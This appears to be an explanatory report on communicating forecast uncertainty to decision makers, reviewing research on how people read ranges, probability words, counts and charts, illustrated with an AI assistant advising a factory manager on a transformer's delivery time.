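Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, asked people directly about the shape of the distribution. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, people saw a range and chose among three descriptions: all values equally likely, middle values more likely, or values near the ends more likely. Without further clues, roughly equal numbers chose each of the first two. Between 8% and 12%, depending on the risk, thought the ends were more likely. One experiment let people reject all three descriptions, and those who did said they distrusted the data or the forecaster. The pattern was similar whether the range was for a quantity such as a temperature or for the probability of an event.

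More numerate people were more likely to imagine a roughly normal shape, which seems to conflict with the flat-looking answers of Rinne and Mazzocco's best mathematicians. The tasks differed, though, and someone may recognise that middle values are more likely but still reason by proportion when asked for a number. Other experiments don't resolve this. Joslyn and Savelli cite one in which most people's probability estimates implied a roughly normal shape, with flatter estimates from the less numerate, and another in which people tended to assume a flat shape.

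A minority of readers treat one end of the range as the answer. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an early study by Johnson and Slovic in which respondents read that a chemical in drinking water most likely posed a cancer risk of 1 in a million, but that the risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half agreed that the highest number was the correct one. In other experiments that Hart and colleagues review, about a fifth of people fixed on an extreme value.

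Some readers assume the distribution that suits them. In two further studies by Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), people's motivations and worldviews influenced the distribution they perceived behind an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy and fluid intelligence didn't explain the effect. According to Hart and colleagues, the effect shrank when people saw a graph of the correct distribution, and in one instance it disappeared. A manager who has promised the board an early restart could likewise take "11 to 37 weeks" to mean that the transformer will probably arrive near week 11. The range alone is consistent with that reading, so an assistant that also gives the median of 19 weeks would leave less room for wishful thinking.

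### Mistaking a range for a fixed quantity

Savelli and Joslyn found that many people, unlike the readers described so far, don't realize that a range expresses uncertainty. They drew an 80% interval for a temperature as a bracket with the point forecast in the middle and a prominent key beside it. When they asked for the most likely daytime high, some people gave the top of the bracket. In all, 36% had mistaken the two ends for the day's high and the night's low. These people also made worse decisions about whether to issue heat or freeze warnings.

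Savelli and Joslyn then tried to prevent the mistake with broken lines, a bar with blurred ends, a reversed bracket, a key inside the forecast and a line marking the real difference between day and night. The mistake stayed about as common. People even made it when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to do arithmetic to get it wrong. Only plain text worked. With it, 94% of readers identified the high and the low correctly, and their decisions were as good as with the picture.

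*Decision making with visualizations* (2018) discusses a related experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people misread error bars in the same way. Joslyn and LeClerc suspected that the bars matched the high and low temperatures people expect from a weather forecast. *Engaging with uncertainty when engagement is uncertain* (2026) notes that error bars and box plots assume some statistical literacy. But people with professional training can make similar mistakes. In a study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters thought a stronger colour on a map meant heavier rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain.

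Readers can also mistake the ends of an interval for the lowest and highest possible values. *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections* (2021) reports an online survey in which participants saw a chart with error bars based on the standard deviation of a set of model projections. The chart didn't show the lowest and highest projections, but fewer than 10% of participants realised this, and participants' confidence stayed fairly high.

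An AI assistant that answers in writing avoids the trouble with brackets, but people can still misread a written range. The manager might suppose that the first parts of the transformer arrive in week 11 and the last in week 37, or that delivery takes 11 weeks with express shipping. Many people misread rain forecasts in a similar way, taking a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. Joslyn and her colleagues found that fewer people made this mistake when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. The assistant could similarly add that the transformer has a 10% chance of arriving before week 11 and a 10% chance of arriving after week 37.

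### Wide ranges, narrow ranges and their edges

A wide range is more likely to contain the outcome than a narrow range inside it, but many people consider the narrow one more certain. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, showed people forecasts from two imaginary teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. Across four experiments, 45% of answers treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. Answers depended heavily on the question asked. People mostly picked the narrow range when asked which conveyed more certainty, but about 40% picked the wide range, the only logical answer, when asked which was more certain to be correct.

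In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo. The students still found it more natural to associate a wide range with uncertainty.

None of these forecasts came with a probability. In earlier work by Løhre and Teigen, people who had to fill in the missing probabilities disagreed about whether a wider range should get a higher probability. So if an advisor writes "11 to 37 weeks" without the "80%", the reader has to guess both the shape of the distribution and the probability that the outcome falls within the range. A reader who takes a wide range as a sign of ignorance may guess a low probability.

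Stating the probability with a range helps. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, described two geologists who predicted how far a flood would reach. One gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts could come from the same distribution. This time 87% of participants found the geologist with the wide range more certain.

But the participants ignored the probabilities once they learned what had happened. The flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the group, always outside the narrow range and inside the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people gave the narrow forecast an average of 3.2 and the wide one 6.1. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so a single miss is little reason to call the forecast wrong. People also didn't give the wide forecast less credit when the flood stopped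 at the edge of its range. In a similar experiment about lava flows, people gave a forecast of 5 to 55 km, with 30 km as the most likely distance, as much credit when the lava reached 55 km as when it reached 45 km, but much less when it reached 65 km.

Teigen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to how accurate a forecast was after one outcome, and their participants did not estimate any probabilities. Still, people who count outcomes inside a range as hits and those outside it as misses may well plan as if nothing outside the range could happen. Wording makes some difference. When the forecaster said the top value "can" occur, people accepted outcomes both above and below it as consistent with the forecast. "It can take 37 weeks" may therefore sound less like a limit than "at most 37 weeks", which would also be false.

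### What a manager might make of 11 to 37 weeks

The table shows what different readers would conclude from "an 80% chance of 11 to 37 weeks". The first reader imagines a normal curve centred on week 24. The second reasons by proportion, extending a flat distribution past both ends of the range until it includes the missing 20%. The third also imagines a flat distribution but takes 11 and 37 weeks as the shortest and longest possible times.

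| Reader | More than 26 weeks | More than 40 weeks | More than 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 42% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Flat, continued past the ends | 44% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Flat, with the ends as limits | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer under the forecast | 26% | 7.8% | 2.3% |

All three readers greatly overestimate the chance that the generator rental will be too short, because they don't know that most of the probability lies in the early part of the range. They also underestimate the chance of a very long wait. The reader with the normal curve is the most sophisticated, but still puts the chance of a 52-week wait at about an eighth of the correct figure. That curve also implies a 1% chance that the transformer arrives before it is ordered, which is impossible.

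At the factory with $1 million at stake, a manager who imagines the normal curve would still rent a standby transformer, but one who treats the ends of the range as limits would not. Not renting has an expected loss of about $78,000, compared with $50,000 for renting.

The errors grow when the manager has a new question. Suppose the transformer hasn't come after 40 weeks and the manager wants to know the chance that it will take more than 52. The correct answer is 29%, but the normal curve gives 5%. A manager who thought 37 weeks was the limit can't calculate the chance at all, because they gave no probability to later delivery.

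### Ways to repair a range

Rinne and Mazzocco recommend 75% intervals instead of the usual 90% or 95%. That is good advice for questions about the middle of a symmetrical distribution, which is what they tested, but it would give readers a worse estimate of the transformer's tail. A 60% interval, the other level that worked well in their experiment, runs from about 13 to 29 weeks. A reader who fits a normal curve to it puts the chance of more than 40 weeks at about 2% and of more than 52 weeks at under 0.1%. Hart and colleagues see a similar trade-off. A narrow range gives people who fixate on the ends less extreme numbers, but the advisor could be accused of hiding the high values.

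The next table compares messages by how tightly they pin down the answers for a reader who assumes nothing about the shape.

| Message | More than 26 weeks | More than 40 weeks | More than 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 11 to 37 weeks | 0–100% | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| The same, with 10% on each side | 10–90% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| 50% chance of 14 to 27 and 80% chance of 11 to 37, each with equal chances on both sides | 25–75% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
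| 80% chance of 11 to 37, with 10% on each side, and a 2.3% chance of more than 52 | 10–90% | 2.3–10% | 2.3% |
| Quantiles: 10%, 11 weeks; 25%, 14; 50%, 19; 75%, 27; 90%, 37; 95%, 45; 99%, 59 | 25–50% | 5–10% | 1–5% |

A stated tail probability is the best remedy if the advisor guesses the right threshold. It also shows that outcomes beyond week 37 are possible, which should discourage readers from treating the range as a limit. But it is of limited help with other thresholds. A list of quantiles suits an advisor who doesn't know what the manager will ask, because it gives an approximate answer to any question about thresholds, provided that it extends well into the tail. Rinne and Mazzocco considered such detail impractical in many situations. An AI assistant can provide it in one more line of text, though none of these experiments tested whether ordinary readers can use such a list.

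Løhre and colleagues suggest giving a narrow and a wide interval together, to satisfy both readers who want precision and those who want certainty. For the transformer, the pair also shows the skew, since the wide interval extends 10 weeks beyond the narrow one on the late side but only 3 on the early side. A numerate reader can also estimate the tail from it. The chance of a later arrival falls from 25% at week 27 to 10% at week 37, and if it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it will be about 7.6% at week 40 and 2.5% at week 52. Both figures are close to the correct ones, partly by luck, because this tail shrinks at a fairly steady rate. The flood experiment gives some reason for caution, because people there saw a 50% and a 90% interval side by side and still judged the narrow one wrong when the outcome fell outside it. However, the two intervals came from different geologists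 and might fare better as a single forecast.

Describing the shape improves the reader's guess, though it doesn't narrow any of the ranges in the table. In the experiments by Dieckmann and colleagues, a best estimate led more people to imagine a roughly normal shape, and simple graphs reduced the disagreement between readers. Hart and colleagues therefore advise describing the distribution behind every range. But a best estimate could mislead readers here. A reader who hears "about 19 weeks, with an 80% chance of 11 to 37" should notice that 19 is not in the middle, but one who has learned to expect a normal curve may ignore this. "With a long tail on the late side" describes the skew correctly, but without numbers, only a reader who knows something like the lognormal curve could use it to arrive at 2.3%.

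Unlike the printed forecasts in these experiments, an AI assistant can check what the manager has understood. Joslyn and her colleagues found that people made fewer mistakes with the temperature bracket after they had used it once to answer questions, but having an experimenter read the key aloud beforehand made no difference. An assistant could ask, "How likely do you now think a wait of more than a year is?" The answer would show which shape the manager has imagined, and working it out would give the manager practice in using the forecast.

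## Are chances best stated in words, percentages or counts?

A tail probability helps the manager only if they understand how large it is. An assistant could write the 7.8% chance of waiting more than 40 weeks as "very unlikely", "8%", "78 in 1,000" or "1 in 13", and people react to these differently.

### What people take "unlikely" to mean

Several organisations that put their forecasts into words have given the words fixed numerical ranges, but the ranges don't match.

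| Scale | "Likely" | "Very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 5–20% |
| NATO intelligence | 60–90% | Less than 10% ("highly unlikely") |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 5–10% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% | 0–10% |

A 58% chance is "likely" on the American scale but "about as likely as not" on the food-safety and climate scales. The long wait for the transformer, which has a 7.8% chance, is "very unlikely" on all four scales. But the European Commission would call a medicine's side effect with the same chance "common", its term for anything between 1% and 10%.

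Most readers don't have the scale in front of them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and people estimated the lowest, highest and most plausible probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. The others could click to open the official scale, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word.

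| What people saw | Overlap of their range with the official one | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with the range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hovering text helped little, partly because only about half the people who had them ever used them. Best estimates also varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for the two negative phrases and 13 for the two positive ones, so two readers of "very unlikely" could easily differ by 20 points.

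The study extended experiments by Budescu and colleagues, who used sentences from IPCC reports and found even less agreement. In one experiment, people's best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with a separate table and 30% with the range in the sentence. The average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were close, at 44% and 54%. The IPCC scale may partly explain this, since its "unlikely" covers everything below 33%, including all of "very unlikely". In replications, including one with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, people again did best with the range in the sentence.

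A forecast that states a chance as a number may not need a word as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. After seeing the NATO scale, each person read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast contained a word, a range such as 60–90%, or both. People understood the range much better than the word, and adding the word to the range did not improve their understanding further. In a study of cancer treatment that Mandel and Irwin describe, readers who saw only a figure such as "up to 1 in 10" overestimated patients' risks, and readers who also saw a word such as "common" overestimated them far more.

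Hart and colleagues tell the food authority's press officers never to replace a probability with a word. If the scientists supply both a number and a word, the number should come first, because English speakers then interpret the two more consistently.

These experiments measured whether readers understood what the author meant, but a reader who understands perfectly may still not know what to do. For the factory with $400,000 at stake, renting starts to pay at a 12.5% chance, which is the middle of the American range for "very unlikely", so that phrase alone can't settle whether to rent.

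### Context, and the case for words

The same word can stand for different chances in different sentences. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), experiments since the 1980s have found that people read a higher chance into a word when the event is common, and also when its consequences are severe, even if it is no more frequent. "A long delay is unlikely" may therefore suggest a larger chance to a manager facing ruin than to one with a spare transformer. Training doesn't remove the effect of context, since weather forecasters who have learned fixed numbers for their words still vary in how they translate them.

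Verbal phrases can also imply a recommendation. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same probability. By choosing between "there is some chance of a long delay" and "a long delay is unlikely", an assistant may unintentionally push the manager towards a decision.

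The main argument for words is that they avoid false precision. The assistant's 20% for a strike is a judgement, but "7.8%" can look like a measurement. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit objected to numbers for this reason when their director introduced them, but they got used to the practice over eight years, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgements behind the reports. Numbers can also be vague, as in "5 to 10%". Words make calibration harder to check, because nobody can tell whether "unlikely" was right without first deciding what it meant. Mandel and Irwin mention the suspicion that some forecasters like words for that reason.

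Readers' preferences are weaker evidence for a format than they seem. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Milne, Glendining and colleagues (2015), in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, showed six formats to 64 people who used emissions estimates at work. Between 40 and 51 of them, depending on the question, said the IPCC's probability phrases gave too little information. Most also took "about as likely as not", which the IPCC defines as 33–66%, to mean more than 50%. Some found the phrases useful, and many wanted them alongside something more exact.

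### How language models use the same words

A word from an AI assistant can mislead if the model and the reader attach different chances to it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at 37%. If a model also writes "unlikely" for chances somewhat higher than readers assume, readers will underestimate the risk.

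Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 26 points, worse than the 25 they would have averaged by always answering 50. Even a small error matters in the tail. Losing 4.5 points would turn 7.8% into 3.3%, and the factory with $1 million at stake would wrongly decide not to rent.

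Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at the words models used in their answers, whereas those earlier tests asked models to define words. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and scored each expression of confidence by the average value people give it. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance when GPT-4o answered school mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues therefore worked out separate values for each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used a given word. A program that processes the model's answers can use these values, but a manager reading "likely" doesn't have them. Both models are now old, and the questions had known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

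An assistant may also have to interpret somebody else's words, such as a supplier's email saying that a strike is likely. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models and 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how likely Sonia thought it was. Seven of the models answered much as people did. But when a sentence concerned a fact that could be checked against general knowledge, whether the fact was true affected the models' answers much more than people's. An assistant that considers a strike improbable might similarly understate the supplier's "likely" when passing it on. The tested models have long been superseded, but an assistant can easily avoid this error by quoting the supplier's word and giving its own probability separately.

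### Counts, and reasoning from effect to cause

For a single chance, percentages and counts work about equally well. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed health experiments published up to 2020 and found strong evidence that people see 10% and "10 in 100" as equally large. Studies conflict on whether people find or remember one format more accurately than the other. In a weather experiment that Hart and colleagues cite, people understood percentages better than counts.

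Even so, *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a recent article on advising patients about broken bones, recommends "X out of 100" as consistently easier to understand. It calls this format a natural frequency, but Ancker and colleagues use that term only for a set of counts that all come from one group. The distinction matters because the best evidence for counts comes from problems that require people to combine several chances.

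To put the transformer forecast into natural frequencies, imagine 1,000 deliveries like this one. A strike affects 200 of them, and about 73 of those take more than 40 weeks. Of the 800 without a strike, about 6 take that long. There are therefore 79 late deliveries, and a strike lies behind 73 of them, or 92% (the earlier 93%, apart from rounding). A reader who has only the percentages must apply Bayes' rule:

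P(strike | late) = (0.20 × 0.36) / (0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0.007) ≈ 0.93

The counts are easier because the 73 and the 6 already reflect how rare strikes are, so the reader only has to add and divide. Counts from separate groups don't reflect this. If the assistant wrote that 363 of 1,000 orders with a strike are late, compared with 7 of 1,000 without one, a reader who added and divided would wrongly get 363 out of 370, or 98%. The group must also be large enough, because with 100 deliveries the counts round to 7 and 1, and the answer falls to 88%.

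Gigerenzer and Hoffrage introduced natural frequencies in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), where students solved 15 Bayesian problems. In the best known, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 100, 80 have a positive mammogram, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* shows that 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result, or about 8%, have cancer. Across the 15 problems, students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with standard probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies.

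*Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems stated in probabilities, and 24% solved those stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Most people failed even with counts, but success rates were higher when the problem stated the combined counts directly. An assistant should therefore write "79 of 1,000 deliveries are late, and 73 of those 79 involve a strike", which leaves the reader almost nothing to work out.

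Training can help more than a change of format. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram from conditional probabilities, and that 87% could do so after learning to translate such probabilities into natural frequencies. An assistant could show managers the translation once and let them try it, since few will take a course before ordering a transformer.

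An assistant that knows the manager will ask about the cause of a delay can state the 93%. Counts are useful when it doesn't know what the manager will ask. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that a problem with two events contains 16 elementary probabilities. Four are for single events, such as a strike, four are for combinations, such as a strike and a long wait, and eight are conditional. A reader can get all 16 from the four counts of 73, 127, 6 and 794. But much of the research has tested only the conditional ones, so the 24% may not apply to the rest.

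The counts also apply only to the 40-week threshold. The manager could work out the 29% chance that a delivery already 40 weeks in will pass 52 weeks only if the assistant added that about 23 of the 79 late deliveries take more than 52 weeks. The experiments gave people all the necessary numbers in a short text, much as an assistant would. However, most of them were about groups of patients, and Hart and colleagues question whether counts help as much with a one-off event, where the reader has to imagine the group.

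### Small chances

Much of the research on small chances measures how large they feel rather than whether people understand them. The clearest example is the "1 in X" format. Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings in which this format made a chance seem larger or more worrying than a percentage or a fixed denominator did, and 6 in which it made no difference. They also found at least moderate evidence that the format affects what people do or intend to do about their health, which they found for only two other influences, anecdotes and framing. "1 in 13" may therefore make the manager readier to rent a standby transformer than "8%" would, though both describe the same chance.

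Pighin and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier experiments showed people one chance in one format. Comparing two chances raises a different problem, because in the "1 in X" format the smaller chance has the larger number. The chance of waiting more than 40 weeks is 1 in 13, and the chance of waiting more than 52 weeks is 1 in 44. These are easier to compare as "78 in 1,000" and "23 in 1,000". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better when denominators match. This is one of the few firm results in their review of comprehension, which covers 218 findings from 99 articles and rates most of the evidence weak or insufficient.

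Fixed denominators may have a drawback, because people sometimes react to the first number and ignore the second. If so, "78 in 1,000" would feel more alarming than "8 in 100". Two early experiments found this effect on how risky something felt, but most of the later findings Ancker and colleagues list show no difference. The evidence on decimals is clearer. In one large study, people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each added decimal place, up to three. Extra digits also made the chance seem larger. "8%" is therefore better than "7.8%" for the manager, unless a calculation depends on the difference.

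Framing also affects how likely an outcome seems. People who read "90% chance of success" think success is more likely than people who read "10% chance of failure" do, and there is somewhat weaker evidence of the same effect for bad outcomes. Hart and colleagues recommend that short messages for the public state the more likely outcome, as in "92% certain to arrive within 40 weeks". That wording may reassure a manager whose main concern is the 8% chance of a later arrival, so an assistant should give both figures.

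Small chances also add up over time. If the new transformer has an independent 1% chance of failing in each year of service, its chance of failing within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% is relevant to a one-year insurance policy and the 26% to buying a permanent spare. Ancker and colleagues found one experiment in which a lifetime risk seemed much larger to people than a ten-year risk. The lifetime figure was larger, so their reaction may have been reasonable. An assistant should always state the period and calculate the chance for the period the decision covers, because someone who doesn't know the formula can't easily work out one figure from the other.

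Advisors often compare a small chance with a familiar one, such as the chance of a car accident. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that such comparisons don't change how large or worrying the small chance seems. A manager deciding whether to rent may find it more useful to compare the chance with the level at which renting starts to pay, which is 5% for the factory with $1 million at stake.

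## Which displays let people read off a probability they were not told?

A message in words or numbers contains only the chances the advisor thought to include. With a chart of the waiting time, the manager can read other chances, such as that of waiting more than 33 weeks, without asking again. How well this works depends on what the chart contains and how accurately people read it.

### How to read a tail probability from each display

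An error bar is a line drawn through a point forecast, usually ending at two quantiles. A 95% bar for the transformer runs from 9 to 51 weeks. The manager can see that 2.5% of the probability lies beyond week 51, but has to guess how much lies between weeks 40 and 51. Fitting a normal curve to the two ends gives an 18% chance of more than 40 weeks, but the correct figure is 7.8%. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, add that error bars are ambiguous, because some show a standard error, which measures how precisely somebody has estimated an average. Such a bar would not show the range for a single delivery.

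A box plot has a box from the 25% to the 75% quantile, a line at the median, and lines called whiskers that extend to more extreme values. Conventions differ on where the whiskers end. If they cover 99% of the probability, the box for the transformer forecast runs from 14 to 27 weeks and the whiskers end at 7 and 65. Week 40 is on the upper whisker, so a reader can tell only that the chance of a wait longer than 40 weeks is between 0.5% and 25%.

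A fan chart could show the forecast of the supplier's typical delivery time for each month. The reader picks a month and finds where the threshold falls among the shaded bands. Suppose one month's forecast matches the transformer's, with the 70% band ending at 33 weeks and the 90% band at 45, and equal chances above and below each band. The chance of more than 33 weeks is then 15% and the chance of more than 45 is 5%, so the chance of more than 40 weeks is between 5% and 15%.

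Some readers may only check whether a band reaches the threshold. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites experiments with wind forecasts in which people were more cautious when the band covered 95% of the probability than when it covered 50%, which suggests they did this. A manager who did the same would consider a 40-week wait impossible if shown an 80% band, which ends at 37 weeks, but possible if shown a 90% band.

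Density and cumulative plots both show the probability on either side of any threshold. On a density plot, the reader judges what share of the area lies to the right of week 40. On a cumulative plot, the reader goes up from week 40 to the curve, reads 92% on the vertical axis and subtracts it from 100%. This second method is exact, but the tail takes up little of the chart. On a chart 10 cm high, the curve at week 52 is about 2 mm from the top.

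Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, compared nine displays, including density and cumulative plots. Well-educated participants with little or no technical training estimated the mean of a quantity, such as snow depth, and the chances that it would exceed a given value or fall between two values. Different displays worked best for different questions. Cumulative plots on their own severely misled some people about the mean, probably because, as Kay and colleagues point out, nothing on the curve marks it. On the transformer's cumulative curve, for example, the mean of 22 weeks is at an unmarked point about 63% of the way up. People with a rusty knowledge of statistics did no better than the others, and even those with a good basic knowledge did less well than Ibrekk and Morgan would have liked.

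### Building a dotplot for the transformer

Judging areas is difficult, so Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot, whose equally likely dots people can count. Random draws would give a different picture each time, so the designer uses evenly spaced quantiles instead. For 20 dots, we can divide the probability into 20 slices of 5% and put a dot at the middle of each, which means at the 2.5% quantile, the 7.5% quantile and so on up to 97.5%. For the transformer, the first dot is at 9 weeks and the last five are at about 28, 31, 35, 40.5 and 51. Dots that are close together go into the same stack. Turned on its side, the chart looks like this:

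| Weeks | Dots |
|---|---|
| 8–12 | ● ● ● |
| 12–16 | ● ● ● ● |
| 16–20 | ● ● ● ● |
| 20–24 | ● ● ● |
| 24–28 | ● ● |
| 28–32 | ● |
| 32–36 | ● |
| 36–40 | |
| 40–44 | ● |
| 44–48 | |
| 48–52 | ● |

Two dots lie beyond week 40, so the manager reads a 10% chance of a longer wait, compared with the correct 7.8%. One of them is only just past the line, and a manager who overlooked it would read 5%. Five dots lie beyond week 26, which gives 25% instead of 26%. With 20 dots, a correct count is never off by more than 2.5 percentage points.

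The manager can also start from a probability and read off a wait. A manager who accepts a 10% risk of a late delivery counts two dots from the right and plans for a wait between the second and third dots, which are at 40.5 and 35 weeks. The correct 90% quantile is 37 weeks.

Kay and colleagues tested the chart on 541 people, 90% of whom already used a Seattle app that predicts bus arrivals. Each person worked through four scenarios with two questions each. In one, they wanted to buy a coffee before catching the bus and had to estimate the chance that it would arrive within 10 minutes. The forecasts came from about two weeks of real arrival times. Each scenario used a different display: a density plot, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots, or a "stripeplot", which represents 50 quantiles as thin lines. Nobody told the participants the probabilities, so they had to estimate them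 from the display, as a manager with an unanticipated question would.

People's estimates varied least when they saw 20 dots. When the true chance was 50%, the standard deviation of their estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with 100 dots or a density plot, and 16 with stripes. The standard deviation with density plots was 1.15 times that with 20 dots, with a plausible range of 1.04 to 1.26, though Kay and colleagues call this a difference in variance. Average estimates were slightly too high with every display. Kay and colleagues suspect that the long right tail of bus delays caused this, and the transformer forecast also has a long right tail.

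The 20-dot plot has a small advantage, which Kay and colleagues attribute to people's ability to recognise up to about four objects at a glance. Its stacks are rarely more than five dots high. With 100 dots, people seem to give up counting and judge the area, as they would on a density plot. Average confidence was also highest with 20 dots, at 81 out of 100, compared with 73 for the next-best display. The 20-dot plot was the only display on which more confident people tended to make smaller errors, though the correlation was weak. But people found the density plot more attractive, scoring it 66 out of 100 against 43 for the 20-dot plot.

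Counting dots requires little knowledge of the subject, so this result should carry over to an assistant's forecast better than most, even though a factory manager has far less experience with transformers than bus passengers have with arrival times.

### Showing one outcome at a time

A hypothetical outcome plot of the transformer forecast might show a mark at 16 weeks in one frame of the animation, at 23 in the next and at 14 in the next. To estimate the chance of waiting more than 40 weeks, the manager counts the frames with the mark beyond 40 and divides by the number of frames watched.

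In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared these animations with 95% error bars and violin plots, which are density plots mirrored about their axis. They showed invented measurements of chemicals in seawater to 288 people recruited online, 96 for each display. The animation changed every 0.4 seconds, and viewers could pause or step through it.

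For one question, people estimated how often a measurement would be above a red dot on the chart. The table gives their average error in percentage points.

| Chance of a value beyond the dot | Animation | Violin plot | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0% | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 5% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| 12% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| 39% | 13 | 10 | 11 |

The dot was below the mean in a random half of cases, so the right answer in the third row, for example, was sometimes 88% instead of 12%. Somebody who answered "never" for every high dot and "always" for every low one would have been off by 12 points in that row, about the same as the people who studied the charts, and by only 5 points in the row above. A few large mistakes can raise an average like this considerably, but the results still give little reason to trust what untrained people read from the tail of any of these displays. The violin plot's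 35-point average error may be partly due to the chart's scale, since the distribution was narrow and the vertical axis covered 160 units.

The animations were clearly better when the question involved two chemicals. When people estimated how often B would exceed A, their average error was 9 to 13 points with animations and 35 to 63 with the other displays. With three chemicals, the error was 14 points with animations and about 36 with the others. In one pair, A and B averaged 55 and 60 and were strongly positively correlated, so B was larger 85% of the time. Nobody could have worked that out from the error bars or violin plots, because they leave out the correlation. But people did almost as badly with those charts when A and B were independent, even though the charts then contained everything they needed.

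Suppose the manager is choosing between two suppliers who use the same port. If every frame of an animation showed both delivery times, the manager could count how often the second supplier is later, and a port strike would delay both deliveries in the same frames. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a chart of the difference between two quantities would also have made their question easy to answer, but an advisor can draw that chart only after learning that someone wants the comparison.

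The drawback of animations is that people see only a sample. The median viewer watched 89 frames, which takes about 36 seconds. If a viewer counts n frames perfectly and the true chance is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A viewer who counts 89 frames would estimate the 7.8% chance of waiting more than 40 weeks with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A wait of more than 52 weeks would appear in about two of the 89 frames, and about one viewer in eight would never see one. Reducing the standard error for the 52-week chance to half a percentage point would take about 880 frames, or nearly six minutes of careful counting.

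### Letting people draw the outcomes themselves

The decision maker can also run the simulation. In *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), Hogarth and Soyer gave people seven well-known probability problems, with and without the chance to see simulated outcomes one after another. A second experiment asked people to interpret a statistical analysis of investments. Even people with no statistical training made accurate inferences after seeing the outcomes, and many preferred getting the information this way.

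*Communicating forecasts* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2015) later proposed the same approach for forecasts, in which forecasters give decision makers a simulation model to use themselves. It argues that people often don't understand what a described distribution implies, but are good at estimating frequencies from plentiful and unbiased experience. In Hogarth and Soyer's experiments, both statistically sophisticated and naive participants related easily to the simulations, preferred them to analytic descriptions and made better inferences with them.

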